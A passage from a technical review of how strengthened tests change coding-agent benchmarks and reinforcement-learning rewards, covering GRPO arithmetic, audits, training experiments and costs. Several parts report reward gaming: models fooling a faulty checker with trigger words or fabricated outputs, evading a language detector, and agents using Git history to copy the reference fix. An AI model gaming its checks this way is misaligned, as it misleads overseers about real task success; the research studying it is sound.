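*SWE-ABS* allows a rough check of whether GPT-5, which wrote the strengthened tests, overlooks the same things when it writes patches. If it does, the tests should be easier on its own patches. With a minimal agent program, GPT-5's score fell by 16.4 points, from 65.0% to 48.6%. Five other models that originally scored between 63.4% and 67.6% lost 17.0 to 19.0 points with the same kind of program. GPT-5 lost the least, but only by three patches, so any advantage was small. This comparison cannot detect mistakes that all the models share. EvalPlus gave some evidence of shared mistakes, since wrong programs by some models led to tests that also caught wrong programs by other models.

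Models from different companies find different errors. In the SWE-Gym audit, GPT-6.1 Sol labeled 1,088 of the 1,854 passing patches incorrect and Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 705, but only 656 were labeled incorrect by both. GPT-6.1 Sol may have been too strict about some of the 432 patches that it alone labeled incorrect. Requiring both models to agree makes the audit less likely to count correct patches as incorrect, but it leaves out every error that only one model found.

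### What functional tests do not express

A functional test checks what a program does on a chosen input. If two patches behave identically on every input, they will both pass or both fail any suite of such tests, even if one is clear and the other copies the same code into five places. Functional tests therefore cannot measure maintainability, however many a tool generates. Speed and security are easier to test, but they need tests written for that purpose. A slow patch passes if the inputs are small and the time limit is generous, and triggering a security hole may require an input that only an attacker would try. An agent may also interfere with the grading itself, and stricter tests do not necessarily prevent this.

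A project's maintainers can judge all these qualities. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs) written by AI agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would not have merged roughly half of those that passed the tests.

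Maintainers sometimes reject good code too, so METR also had them review human-written pull requests and adjusted its result for the ones they rejected. The figure of one half includes this adjustment. According to daily.dev's summary of the same title, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Maintainers rejected patches because, among other reasons, the code was poor, broke other code or didn't do what the issue asked.

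Half is too high an estimate of the share of false positives, because a patch can be correct and still not be good enough to merge. But The Decoder reports that many of the rejected patches had not fixed the underlying problem. METR also cautions that the result does not show a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities, because they had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor would. A training reward, though, usually depends on the first submission.

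Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark that grades patches by maintainers' standards. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for their own projects and defined what they would merge. The grading combines tests with *rubrics*, lists of criteria for judging a patch. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each criterion has a weight, but a patch that fails any "blocker" criterion scores zero, even if it meets all the others.

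Cognition reports that its benchmark's false-positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. The reduction is relative, so a rate of 20%, for example, would fall to 3.8%. The developers spent more than 40 hours on each task, and a Cognition researcher reviewed every one by hand. That much work is feasible for a modest-sized benchmark but would be hard to repeat for the thousands of tasks in a training collection.

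## What strengthened tests change in reinforcement learning

Every passing patch adds the same amount to a benchmark score, but in training its effect also depends on the other patches the model wrote for the same task. Rejecting one wrong patch can therefore reverse, create or remove an update to the model.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. GRPO groups the attempts at each task and compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of the others in its group (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026, *Rate or Fate?*).

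The comparison produces a number called the *advantage*. If attempt i has the reward rᵢ, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

- Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ.

A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger number means a stronger push. When every reward is 0 or 1, the advantage depends only on how many patches pass. If k of n patches pass, then μ = k/n and σ = √(μ(1 − μ)), which gives

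- √((n − k) / k) for each patch that passes
- −√(k / (n − k)) for each patch that fails.

The table shows three groups of eight patches before and after a new test rejects the wrong ones that had passed.

| Group under the old tests | Wrong patches that had passed | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|
| Four pass, one of them wrong | +1.00 → −0.77 | +1.00 → +1.29 |
| All eight pass, two of them wrong | 0 → −1.73 | 0 → +0.58 |
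| One passes, and it is wrong | +2.65 → 0 | none in the group |

When training compares eight patches for the same task and four pass the old tests, one of them wrongly, it reinforces the wrong patch as much as the three correct ones. A new test that rejects the wrong patch makes training discourage it instead. If all eight pass, their rewards have zero standard deviation, so training systems treat every advantage as zero or drop the group. If two of those eight are wrong, rejecting them creates a strong training signal. A wrong patch is reinforced most when it is the only one that passes, which is most likely to happen on hard tasks. Rejecting it prevents that harm, but all eight patches then fail and the group provides no training signal.

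The same arithmetic applies when a test rejects a correct patch. In one group for pandas-53409, the task whose test requires the developers' exact warning text, two of eight patches passed. The formula gives those two +1.73 each, and the four patches that failed only this test −0.58 each. For moto-5137, where the test also requires a change to a function not mentioned in the issue, Zhang and colleagues found that only one of 40 attempts was rewarded. That patch was the only one that changed the extra function, so training on its group taught the model to do more than the issue required.

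Some systems don't divide by σ. *Arctic-SWE* leaves the division out, and Zhang and colleagues use the loss of Dr. GRPO, a variant designed without it. Without the division, the wrong patch in the first row goes from +0.5 to −0.375, and the two in the second row go from 0 to −0.75. Both changes are in the same direction as with the division. In a pair of runs by Liu and colleagues, scores averaged 1.7 points lower with the division, but their runs of a single recipe also differ by roughly 2 points.

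### When a noisy reward still points the right way

Let s be the probability that the model writes a correct patch. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the probability that a correct patch passes, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the probability that a wrong one does. The expected reward is

- E[r] = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR = FPR + s × (TPR − FPR).

So the expected reward increases linearly with the true success rate, with slope J = TPR − FPR (Youden's index). On average, a correct patch's advantage exceeds a wrong patch's by J/σ.

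Adding a test can only lower TPR and FPR or leave them unchanged. It steepens the slope if it lowers FPR more than TPR. Suppose the original tests accept 90% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.60. If added tests reduce these rates to 85% and 15%, J rises to 0.70. If they reduce them to 70% and 15% instead, J falls to 0.55, and the reward is worse than with the original tests even though the added tests reject as many wrong patches as in the first case.

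In the SWEPATCHTEST results, GPT-5.6-sol's strict tests had a J of about 0.39. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected fewer incorrect patches but had a J of about 0.51, which would make them the better reward. Tao and colleagues trained a test writer using balanced accuracy, which equals (1 + J)/2 and so ranks tests in the same order as J.

Rad and colleagues worked out what the slope does over a whole training run. Let p be the probability that the model's answer to a given task is wrong, and η the size of the training steps. In the simplest version of their model,

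- dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is above zero, errors die out. If it is zero, nothing systematic happens, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over. Their conclusion is that random errors change the rate of learning but not its fate. At J = 0.5, for example, training needs about twice as many steps. (The paper's formula for the ratio of the two speeds has J upside down, but the text and the equation above agree.)

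The equation also implies that false positives and false negatives matter at different times. Once nearly all answers are correct, few wrong ones are left to pass by mistake, but correct ones can still fail. The remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the tests produce only false positives, but in proportion to 1/t if they produce any false negatives.

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training the small model Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with randomly corrupted rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

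Real tests don't make random errors, though, because they give the same patch the same verdict every time unless they are flaky. If a model only ever writes two versions of the toy function `shorten`, the correct one with `<=` and the wrong one with `<`, both always pass the two original tests. TPR and FPR are then both 1, J is 0, and the model never learns to prefer the correct version. Catching other wrong patches would make no difference, because the model does not write them. Adding the test `shorten("cat", 3)` raises J from 0 to 1.

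### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors that depend on what the model writes. A model can learn to trigger or avoid such *systematic* errors, so their frequency can change during training. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always check the true answer, and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then built particular faults into the checker:

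| Fault in the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Flips some verdicts at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | A longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | A plateau below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | A plateau below the normal level |
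| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse to almost no correct answers |

The false negatives were harmful only until the model learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct but wrong, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the full reward, so learning stopped across the whole training set, as it does for the group of eight in which every patch passes.

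The difference between the two keywords comes from the habits that go with them. A model that opens with "Certainly" can still do the sum properly. A model rewarded for "python" began to write Python-like code and then made up the output. To measure this, Egashira and colleagues took all the answers that contain a trigger t and averaged the advantages that a perfect checker would give them:

- C(t) = average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain t.

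Triggers that were common from the start and had a negative C led to collapse, while those with a positive C led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative C usually disappeared without doing damage.

The error rate at the start of training did not predict these results. In one experiment, checkers that accepted near misses in only one direction, either too high or too low, made fewer errors than a checker that accepted both. But the models trained with them ended up worse, apparently because the reward pushed them steadily in one direction.

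For code, this suggests that the loose tests most worth fixing are those that a common and clearly wrong kind of patch can pass. A gap that no attempt reaches does no harm in training, even if many mutants survive in it. But these experiments used arithmetic and planted one fault at a time, whereas a collection of repositories has thousands of different gaps. Those gaps are also harder to reuse, since a model can add "Certainly" to every answer, but a patch that exploits a gap in Pillow's tests will not help it with Django.

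Software agents have some shortcuts that work on any task. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs with a 9B model, the project folders still contained the later history of the code, including the developers' fix. The share of attempts that used a Git command to view this history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Additional tests would not have caught this, because the copied patches were correct, but the run shows how quickly training can spread a method that earns reward.

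### Training on 4,889 repaired test suites

Liu and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find out whether stronger tests produce a better coding agent. They started with the 5,351 of 17,861 tasks where their audit had found that a plausible but wrong patch could earn the full reward.

The auditing agent also scored correct patches that differed from the reference, and it judged the tests too restrictive on another 3,143 tasks (17.6%). It is important to check for both loose and restrictive tests because an auditor that searches only for loose ones is biased toward calling every suite loose.

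A clear example comes from classify-imports, a tool that sorts Python's import statements. The issue asks for a property that is true if an import begins with a dot. In simplified form:

```python
# correct patch
return module.startswith(".")

# wrong patch
return "." in module
```

The wrong patch also returns true for `import foo.bar`, contrary to the issue, but it passes all 60 tests because none of them uses a name with a dot in the middle. In other cases the label "wrong" is more debatable. One issue for the hardware-design library Amaranth is a request to rename a class from `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`. The agent's "wrong" patch adds the line `EnumType = EnumMeta`, which makes the new name work without renaming anything. Some maintainers might accept that, at least for a while. The records of what each patch did also come from the agent, and Liu and colleagues did not independently rerun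 the patches.

A second agent then tried to repair the 5,351 loose suites. It could see the reference patch, but every new test had to follow from the issue or from the project's established public behavior. Its instructions ruled out tests of private functions, internal constants and the developers' wording. The agent left 281 suites unchanged because it decided they were not loose, and another 161 attempts failed for technical reasons or ran out of turns. The remaining 4,909 suites gained a little over four new tests per task on average.

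Some of the best repairs correct an existing test instead of adding a new one. One test contained the line `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, apparently meant to check that a list has one entry. In Python, the second argument of `assertTrue` is only a message to print on failure, so any non-empty list passes. The agent replaced the line with one that compares the list to the exact list expected.

After dropping 20 unusable repairs, Liu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the remaining 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the strengthened tests. They evaluated both models on 483 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with four attempts at each task.

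| | Original tests | Strengthened tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | at most 55.5% through step 350 | 59.1% at step 200 |
| Training tasks mastered by step 250 | 40.9% | 29.0% |

The model trained with the strengthened tests scored higher at every step where the two were compared. By step 200 it had passed the best score the other model reached in 350 steps. It did this while mastering fewer training tasks (a task is mastered when all eight patches in a group pass).

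Their main text goes too far in treating the gap in mastery as an estimate of how much of the other model's success was false, because the two models had learned from different rewards and no longer wrote the same patches. They more or less admit this in their appendix. Tests that wrongly reject correct patches would also reduce mastery. Nobody has measured how many correct or wrong patches the repaired suites reject.

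The higher benchmark score is better evidence because it comes from other tasks, with tests that neither run had trained on. But there was only one run per set of tests. Liu and colleagues also trained a 9B model on a larger set of tasks that included the repaired ones. The model scored 65.7%, compared with 63.8% for an earlier run without the repaired tasks. The team also changed two other settings and does not attribute the gain to the tests.

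The training system may also have amplified the benefit, because it permanently retires a task once the model masters it. Loose tests reward wrong patches, so they also cause the system to retire tasks that the model has not really learned. By step 250, the run with the original tests had retired about 580 more tasks than the run with strengthened tests. In a separate run, the 4B model's average reward on retired tasks fell from about 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. Part of the advantage of the strengthened tests could come from keeping more tasks in use, which would matter less in a system without retirement.

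### Hardening 143 of 512 tasks, with three seeds

Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller but better-replicated experiment. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 512 tasks that had passed their audit for unfair tests, then repeated the training with counterexample tests added to 143 of them. They ran each version three times with different random seeds, using the same seeds and task orders for both versions. Each run lasted 80 steps, or two and a half passes over the tasks.

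On the hardened tasks, the training reward was about 13 points lower than before, while on the other 369 it hardly changed. The new tests reject patches that used to pass, so a lower reward is expected even if the model learned nothing from them. To separate the effect of stricter grading from that of training, Zhang and colleagues regraded the patches written by two of the models trained without the new tests, this time including those tests. The reward fell by 13.2 and 14.5 points. Patches from the models trained with the new tests passed only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the regraded patches, so those models had barely adapted.

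The scores on held-out tasks did not show a clear change either:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with new tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Adding the tests changed the average by −0.1 points on Verified and +1.1 points on Pro. The paired differences on Pro were −1.8, +0.1 and +5.1 points for the three seeds, so the average would be slightly negative without the third. Based on the spread between seeds, a rough 95% interval for the true effect is about 0 ± 2.3 points on Verified and 1.1 ± 9 points on Pro. The experiment is reasonable evidence against a large benefit on Verified, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect on Pro.

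The clearer gain came from dealing with tests that reject correct patches. Training on the audited tasks beat training on the original ones by 2.4 points on Verified and 2.7 on Pro, and the two sets were equal in size and similar in difficulty. They shared 314 tasks, and only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired issue, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of replacing faulty tasks with sound ones. Averaged over the two benchmarks, every run on the audited tasks gained more than any run on the original ones.

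A simpler filter, which drops tasks the model never solved before training, worked less well because with GRPO the model learns only from groups of patches whose rewards differ. The original set contained 57 faulty tasks of this kind. They made up 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of those with differing rewards, because nearly all their patches failed. Another 85 faulty tasks, which the model sometimes solved, made up 19.5% of the groups with differing rewards. The filter therefore removes faulty tasks that mostly waste computing time and keeps the ones that train the model.

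Part of the benefit may come from the hard tasks in the audited set, which a model could really solve. They supplied 6.9% of the useful groups, compared with 2.6% for the never-solved tasks in the original set. Zhang and colleagues could not separate this effect from that of removing misleading rewards.

These results seem to contradict the arithmetic experiments, in which false negatives only delayed learning and false positives did the lasting damage. Run length explains some of the difference, because a delay looks like a loss if training stops after 80 steps. The false negatives also differ in kind. A model can discover by trial and error that a checker rejects English, and this helps with every later sum. But it cannot work out the name of a private helper function, and knowing one such name doesn't help with the next task. Egashira and colleagues themselves point out that a model cannot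 learn in an area where the checker rejects everything.

The false positives also differ. Among the 9B model's passing patches on hardened tasks, the share that the new tests would reject stayed at about 19% throughout training. If the model had found a general way to fool the original tests, that share should have risen. The wrong patches look more like ordinary mistakes than a learned trick, which may be why rejecting some of them changed so little.

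### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differ most obviously in the share of tasks they changed. Liu and colleagues chose tasks for their loose tests and repaired nearly every suite in their training set, while Zhang and colleagues added tests to 28% of their tasks. The gap in *Arctic-SWE* at step 200 was at least 3.6 points. If the benefit were proportional to the share of tasks changed, Zhang and colleagues should have found a gap of about one point, which is too small to detect with three seeds. The results may therefore not conflict.

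The new tests also check for different mistakes. Those that Zhang and colleagues added check for regressions rather than incomplete fixes, and caught only a quarter of the regressions in later patches. In *Arctic-SWE*, 84% of the new tests in two of the three collections fail on the old code (51% in the third), so most of them check the behavior that the issue asks for. Stricter tests of the fix itself seem more likely to improve an agent's ability to fix issues. However, a test that fails on the old code could still accept every plausible wrong patch.

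The length of training probably contributes too. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models trained on the audited and original tasks scored similarly on 100 separate development tasks for the first 40 steps. By step 80, the models trained on the original tasks had fallen to 48.0% from a peak of 52.5% at step 30, while those trained on the audited tasks ended at 53.0%. If loose tests also lower scores late in training, 80 steps may be too few to show it. Liu and colleagues trained for more than four times as long.

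However, the result in *Arctic-SWE* may be partly luck. One run led at every comparison, but successive measurements of a run are not independent, and a run that starts well may simply stay ahead. Zhang and colleagues' three runs on the original tasks differed only in their seeds, yet their scores on Verified ranged from 58.1% to 62.3%. A gap of 3.6 points between two single runs is smaller than that 4.2-point spread. Liu and colleagues estimate that scores vary by about 2 points between runs, which makes their result look more solid, but that estimate is for averages over several checkpoints.

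Both groups used benchmarks with weak tests, so those tests do not explain the disagreement, but they may hide part of the benefit in both studies. If training teaches a model to write a correct patch where it used to write a wrong one that passed, the model's score stays the same. Neither group regraded its final models with the strengthened tests from SWE-ABS or PROBE, which would show such an improvement, although those tests also reject some correct patches.

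The share of tasks changed and the kind of test seem the most likely causes, but chance remains a serious possibility until someone repeats the larger experiment. The two models also differed in size, and only Liu and colleagues removed tasks from training once the model had mastered them. A useful repetition would use several random seeds and the same 4,889 tasks, keeping mastered tasks in training.

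In both studies, training reward was a poor guide to the quality of the tests. In *Arctic-SWE*, strengthening the tests lowered mastery while held-out scores rose. In another comparison in that paper, 7,500 tasks that had passed the whole audit gave better held-out scores than 7,500 that mostly had not, but this time mastery was higher too (35.3% against 23.8%). In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the set that excluded tasks that were never solved produced the highest training reward but no more improvement on held-out tasks than the original set.

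### Getting more from the existing tests

In *CodeLift*, Xu and colleagues change the reward without adding tests. They target groups in which every patch fails at least one test. An all-or-nothing reward gives no signal in these groups, even if some patches are much better than others.

Rewarding the share of tests passed caused training to collapse. Most tests in a repository check old behavior that nearly every patch preserves, and some features have dozens of tests while others have one. Among patches that changed anything, the average penalty for breaking old behavior was 3.71 times the average reward for real progress, so an agent could do well by changing as little as possible.

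CodeLift groups together all tests that the same patches pass and fail, and treats each group as one requirement. It also merges patches with identical results. For each group of tests g, let d(g) be the share of distinct patch results that fail it. The weight of the group is

- w(g) = d(g) / (sum of d over all groups of tests),

and a patch's reward is the total weight of the groups it passes. Suppose a task has 50 tests of old behavior, ten tests of one new feature and one test of another. Four patches all preserve the old behavior:

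| Patch | New features that work | All-or-nothing reward | Share of tests passed | CodeLift reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | both | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B | the one with ten tests | 0 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| C | the one with one test | 0 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| D | neither | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |

The 50 old tests get no weight because every patch passes them. Half of the patches fail the tests for each new feature, so the two features count equally, however many tests each has. If a later patch breaks the old behavior, the old tests regain some weight. The method also scores the code at points during an attempt when the agent ran its own tests, so useful early work can earn credit even if a later edit spoils it.

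Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on tasks from R2E-Gym and measured its success on a single attempt:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 12.2% |
| All or nothing | 34.6% | 16.5% |
| Weighted tests, final patch only | 35.8% | 19.9% |
| Complete CodeLift | 38.3% | 20.2% |

On average, 75.1% of groups gave a learning signal with CodeLift, compared with 47.9% with the all-or-nothing reward. Each method was trained only once, with the same seed, so the 1.2-point gain from weighting alone on Verified could be chance. The complete method's 3.7-point gain is more persuasive, and the method also did better in a second setting with a different model and set of tasks.

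A wrong patch that passes every test still gets a reward of 1. The weighting can also magnify the effect of a faulty test. If a test rejects correct patches over an accidental detail, few patches pass it, so CodeLift gives it a high weight. But the effect is milder than under the usual rule, because a correct patch that fails only that test keeps its credit for the others.

Weighting and strengthened tests could work well together. Stricter tests leave more groups in which no patch passes every test, and partial credit would let the model learn from those groups. Xu and colleagues used only the tests that came with their training tasks, so they did not try the combination.

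## What the methods cost

A check that is affordable for a benchmark of 500 tasks may be too expensive in training, where even a small run produces thousands of patches. There are three separate costs: building extra tests once for each task, comparing each new candidate patch with the reference, and running a larger suite every time the training system calculates a reward. For N tasks, P compared patches and R graded rollouts, the total is

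- N × b + P × c + R × t,

where b is the cost of strengthening one task's tests, c the cost of one comparison, and t the cost of the extra running time per rollout. UTBoost, SWE-ABS and PROBE produce fixed suites, so c is zero once the tests exist. PatchDiff needs no suite in advance, but c comes due again for every new patch.

### Reported costs

| Method | Model use per task | Tokens per task | Time per task |
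|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | $1.60 | 42,000 | 12.3 minutes |
| SWE-ABS with GPT-5 | $2.50 | 81,000 | 18.5 minutes |
| Audit of SWE-Gym | at least $1.30 | not reported | at most two hours for most tasks |
| PROBE | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| PatchDiff | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The $1.60 comes from Yu and colleagues, who used GPT-4o at 2024 prices. UTBoost's token count and running time come from *SWE-ABS*, which also gives a price of $2.10 per task with the open model GLM-4.7. The $1.30 is a minimum because Zhang and colleagues did not price the agent runs that used GPT models. None of the five papers reports how many hours people spent.

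The dollar costs seem too high for the token counts. Dividing one by the other gives $31 per million tokens for SWE-ABS and $38 for UTBoost, but OpenAI's list price for output from either model was $10 per million. The token counts probably leave out some calls, so the dollar figures are safer to rely on.

*SWE-ABS* puts the cost per strengthened task at $4.98 for its own method and $80 for UTBoost. The $80 is UTBoost's total cost of $800 divided by the ten tasks on which its tests rejected a newer agent's patch. Dividing by the 26 tasks that Yu and colleagues originally found would give about $31, which is six times SWE-ABS's cost instead of sixteen. None of these figures includes human review.

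Creating and filtering mutants takes 30% of SWE-ABS's running time, not counting the time spent writing tests against them. Those tests account for 22% of the total fall in the agents' scores. Someone with a small budget could reasonably skip the mutants and cover more tasks.

PROBE could more obviously save test runs by cutting back on rule-based variants. It may run the developers' tests up to 330 times per task. Up to 320 of those runs check rule-based variants, which added only 12 of the 329 rejections that Li and colleagues report.

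Yu and colleagues also spent 300 hours running tests on the reference and candidate patches. The leaderboards they used contained about 10,950 passing patches, so this was about 1.6 minutes per patch. They do not say how many servers they used, so the total machine time could be higher.

### A budget for one training run

Strengthening 5,000 tasks at $1.60 each costs $8,000, or $12,500 at SWE-ABS's price. This is a one-time cost because later training runs can reuse the tests.

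The runs by Zhang and colleagues give a realistic number of patches. Each had 80 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task:

- 80 × 16 × 8 = 10,240 rollouts.

A little over half of the attempts, about 5,000, passed the issue tests. A patch that fails these tests gets no reward anyway, so a per-patch tool would have to compare only the patches that pass. Storing earlier verdicts would avoid few comparisons, because few patches repeat. Before training, eight attempts at each of 512 tasks produced about 2,000 passing patches, of which 1,854 were distinct.

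If a comparison also cost $1.60, checking 5,000 patches would cost $8,000, the same as the fixed suites, but three runs with different seeds would cost $24,000. Even this calculation is too kind to per-patch checking. A run of this length can visit at most 1,280 different tasks, and Zhang and colleagues used 512. Strengthening only those would cost $819. Comparison is cheaper than building suites only if its price is below

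- N × b / (number of runs × P).

| Tasks strengthened | Cost of fixed suites | Break-even price per comparison, one run | Break-even price, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | $819 | $0.16 | $0.05 |
| 5,000 | $8,000 | $1.60 | $0.53 |

One training run took 168 to 401 GPU-hours, or about $500 to $1,200 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Strengthening the 512 tasks would cost about as much as one run of this 9-billion-parameter model. That would add a lot to the cost of a single experiment, but little per experiment if many used the same tasks.

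### When to compare each patch

PatchDiff's developers chose GPT-4o-mini to limit costs, so the model might not cost much more than 16 cents per patch. Running the tests is probably the larger burden. With the settings in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, PatchDiff can write 100 test files for one patch, and each file must run under both that patch and the reference patch. Putting every file through both rounds of repair would bring the total to 600 runs. Each test that reaches the check for flakiness adds 40 more. PatchDiff also runs the project's whole test suite under both patches.

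Checking 5,000 passing patches could require up to 500,000 test files and a million runs before repair. At ten seconds per run, that would take about 2,800 machine-hours. Running UTBoost's tests on the same patches would take about 140 hours, at 1.6 minutes per patch.

The verdicts would also be inconsistent, because PatchDiff writes new tests for each patch. It caught 66% of patches that had failed a developer test. If two attempts in a group contained the same mistake and PatchDiff caught each independently at that rate, it would reject one and accept the other 45% of the time. Training would then push the model towards one copy of the mistake and away from the other. A fixed suite treats both copies alike, apart from random test failures.

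Comparing every patch with the reference makes more sense for a final evaluation. An agent that solves 60% of SWE-bench Verified has 300 passing patches to check, and training doesn't have to wait for the result. Comparison is also useful for auditing a sample during training. Zhang and colleagues sampled 300 passing patches and estimated that 29% were false positives, with a sampling error of about five percentage points. Checking all 5,000 would give a more precise estimate but would rarely change the decision about whether the tests need work.

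Comparison with a reference patch is probably most useful for finding tests worth keeping. Once a test has exposed a real error, it takes almost no work to run on later patches, and PatchDiff's developers expect checking to take less work as the test suites improve. In training, a team could compare a few hundred patches from a pilot run with their reference patches, review the differences, and add the good tests before the main run.

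### Running time in the reward loop

At 1.6 minutes per patch, running extra tests on all 10,240 rollouts would take about 280 machine-hours. Running them only on patches that pass the original tests halves this to about 140 hours without changing any all-or-nothing reward. Liu and colleagues ran up to 252 sandboxes (isolated copies of a project) at once. If the tests were divided evenly among that many sandboxes, they would add little more than half an hour to a whole run.

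A delay to one reward can matter more than the total delay. In the asynchronous training that Liu and colleagues use, the model keeps attempting tasks while the training program updates it, so some attempts come from an older version. The system discards any attempt more than four updates old, and it cannot train on a group of eight attempts until all have finished. One slow attempt can therefore hold up the other seven until they are too old to use.

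This happened in their system when attempts were unevenly distributed among the machines running the model. Better scheduling reduced discarded attempts from 27 to 0.8 per update, and the time per update from 22 minutes to 11.6. Slow tests could have the same effect, though they were not the cause here. At 11.6 minutes per update, a ten-minute test suite would make every attempt almost one update older.

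Time limits prevent a hanging test from blocking a group, but they can make a correct patch fail. *SWE-ABS* stops a test run after 120 seconds. Each sandbox in Liu and colleagues' system reserves a quarter of a processor core and can use up to four cores when they are free. In the worst case, a test that needs ten seconds on an idle machine could need 160 on a busy one. PROBE discards a variant if its test run times out, which makes sense when the goal is to find gaps in the tests. A training system could repeat the run or leave the attempt out of its group instead of giving it a reward of 0.

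The generated suites are already small. PROBE kept an average of 4.8 tests for each strengthened task, and Zhang and colleagues kept 3.4. Removing redundant tests, as EvalPlus did when it cut 764 tests per task to 16, would save less time here because much of the time probably goes into starting the sandbox and loading the project. It could save much more on the developers' full suites. One way, suggested by PatchDiff's records of function calls, is to run only the existing tests that reach a function the candidate changed. A reduced suite can miss a new kind of mistake, so it would be wise to run the full suite occasionally on a sample of patches.

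### Flaky tests

Suppose a task has four new tests, and each fails at random in 1% of runs. A correct patch will then fail at least one of them about 4% of the time. In a group of eight correct patches, the chance of at least one such failure is

- 1 − 0.99³² ≈ 28%.

When one correct patch fails in a group that should have no effect on training, the model is trained against that patch. The patch gets an advantage of −2.65, the largest possible penalty in a group of eight.

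A test that fails in 1% of runs has an 82% chance of passing 20 in a row, so running each test 20 times beforehand would miss most such tests. Catching 95% of them would take about 300 runs each, or 1.5 million suite runs for 5,000 tasks.

Repeating a test only when it rejects a patch that passed the original suite saves compute. If the random failures are independent, two in a row happen once in 10,000 cases. The new tests by Zhang and colleagues rejected about 19% of passing patches on the tasks that had them. At that rate, a run with 5,000 passing patches would need about 950 repeats. The drawback is that a patch with a real but intermittent fault may pass the second time.

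### Human review and lost tasks

At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, human review costs more than SWE-ABS's model charges once it takes over three minutes per task. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks. If that took ten minutes per task, doing the same for 5,000 tasks would take 833 hours and cost about $42,000, more than three times the model charges.

Reviewing every difference that PatchDiff finds would be even less practical in training. If it flagged 29.6% of passing patches, as it did on SWE-bench Verified, a run with 5,000 passing patches would leave 1,480 to review, and reviewers might be unable to decide whether about two-thirds of those are correct. Leaving out human review also carries a risk, since tests that reject correct patches damage training too.

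Some tasks are lost no matter how much anyone spends. Of the 2,265 tasks that entered the SWE-Gym audit, 1,087 remained at the end. The small model already solved 379 of those on every attempt, so it could learn from only 708. At $1.30 per audited task, the audit cost at least $4.16 per useful task. Losses were greatest among the hardest tasks, and only 138 of the remaining tasks were ones the model had never solved.

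### Cheaper steps

Running all the developers' existing tests needs no language model, and in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* it exposed 68 wrong patches. The full suite has to run on the reference patch only once per task, because the results can be reused for later candidates.

The study doesn't report how much machine time the complete test suite takes. If a suite takes ten minutes, running it on 5,000 passing patches would take 833 machine-hours, several times as long as UTBoost's tests. For projects with slow suites, it would be better to run the complete suite on a sample of patches and add any useful tests to the reward.

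Dropping tasks with suspect tests is cheaper still, but someone has to find them first. Liu and colleagues judged the tests too loose in 30% of their tasks. If that share is typical, screening every task and strengthening just the loose tests saves money only if screening costs less than 70% of what strengthening does, or $1.12 at UTBoost's price. Dropping every task the model never solves costs almost nothing, but it did not improve Zhang and colleagues' results.

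Whether to repair or drop a loose test suite depends on how many tasks are available. Liu and colleagues had 7,500 tasks that passed their whole audit, and repairing loose suites recovered another 4,909. At the prices of UTBoost and SWE-ABS, attempting all 5,351 repairs would cost between $8,600 and $13,400, or $1.74 to $2.73 per recovered task. That seems reasonable for a long training run that would otherwise run out of tasks. An 80-step run on 512 tasks could use only tasks that passed the audit and skip the repairs.

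An audit that takes less work might also be good enough. Zhang and colleagues compared a single model's ratings, made without running any alternative fixes, with the full audit's final verdict on whether a task's tests reject correct patches. The two agreed on 91% of tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 and 95% with GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the full audit cleared a task without further checks whenever both models saw no problem. Nobody has yet trained an agent on tasks selected by such ratings alone.
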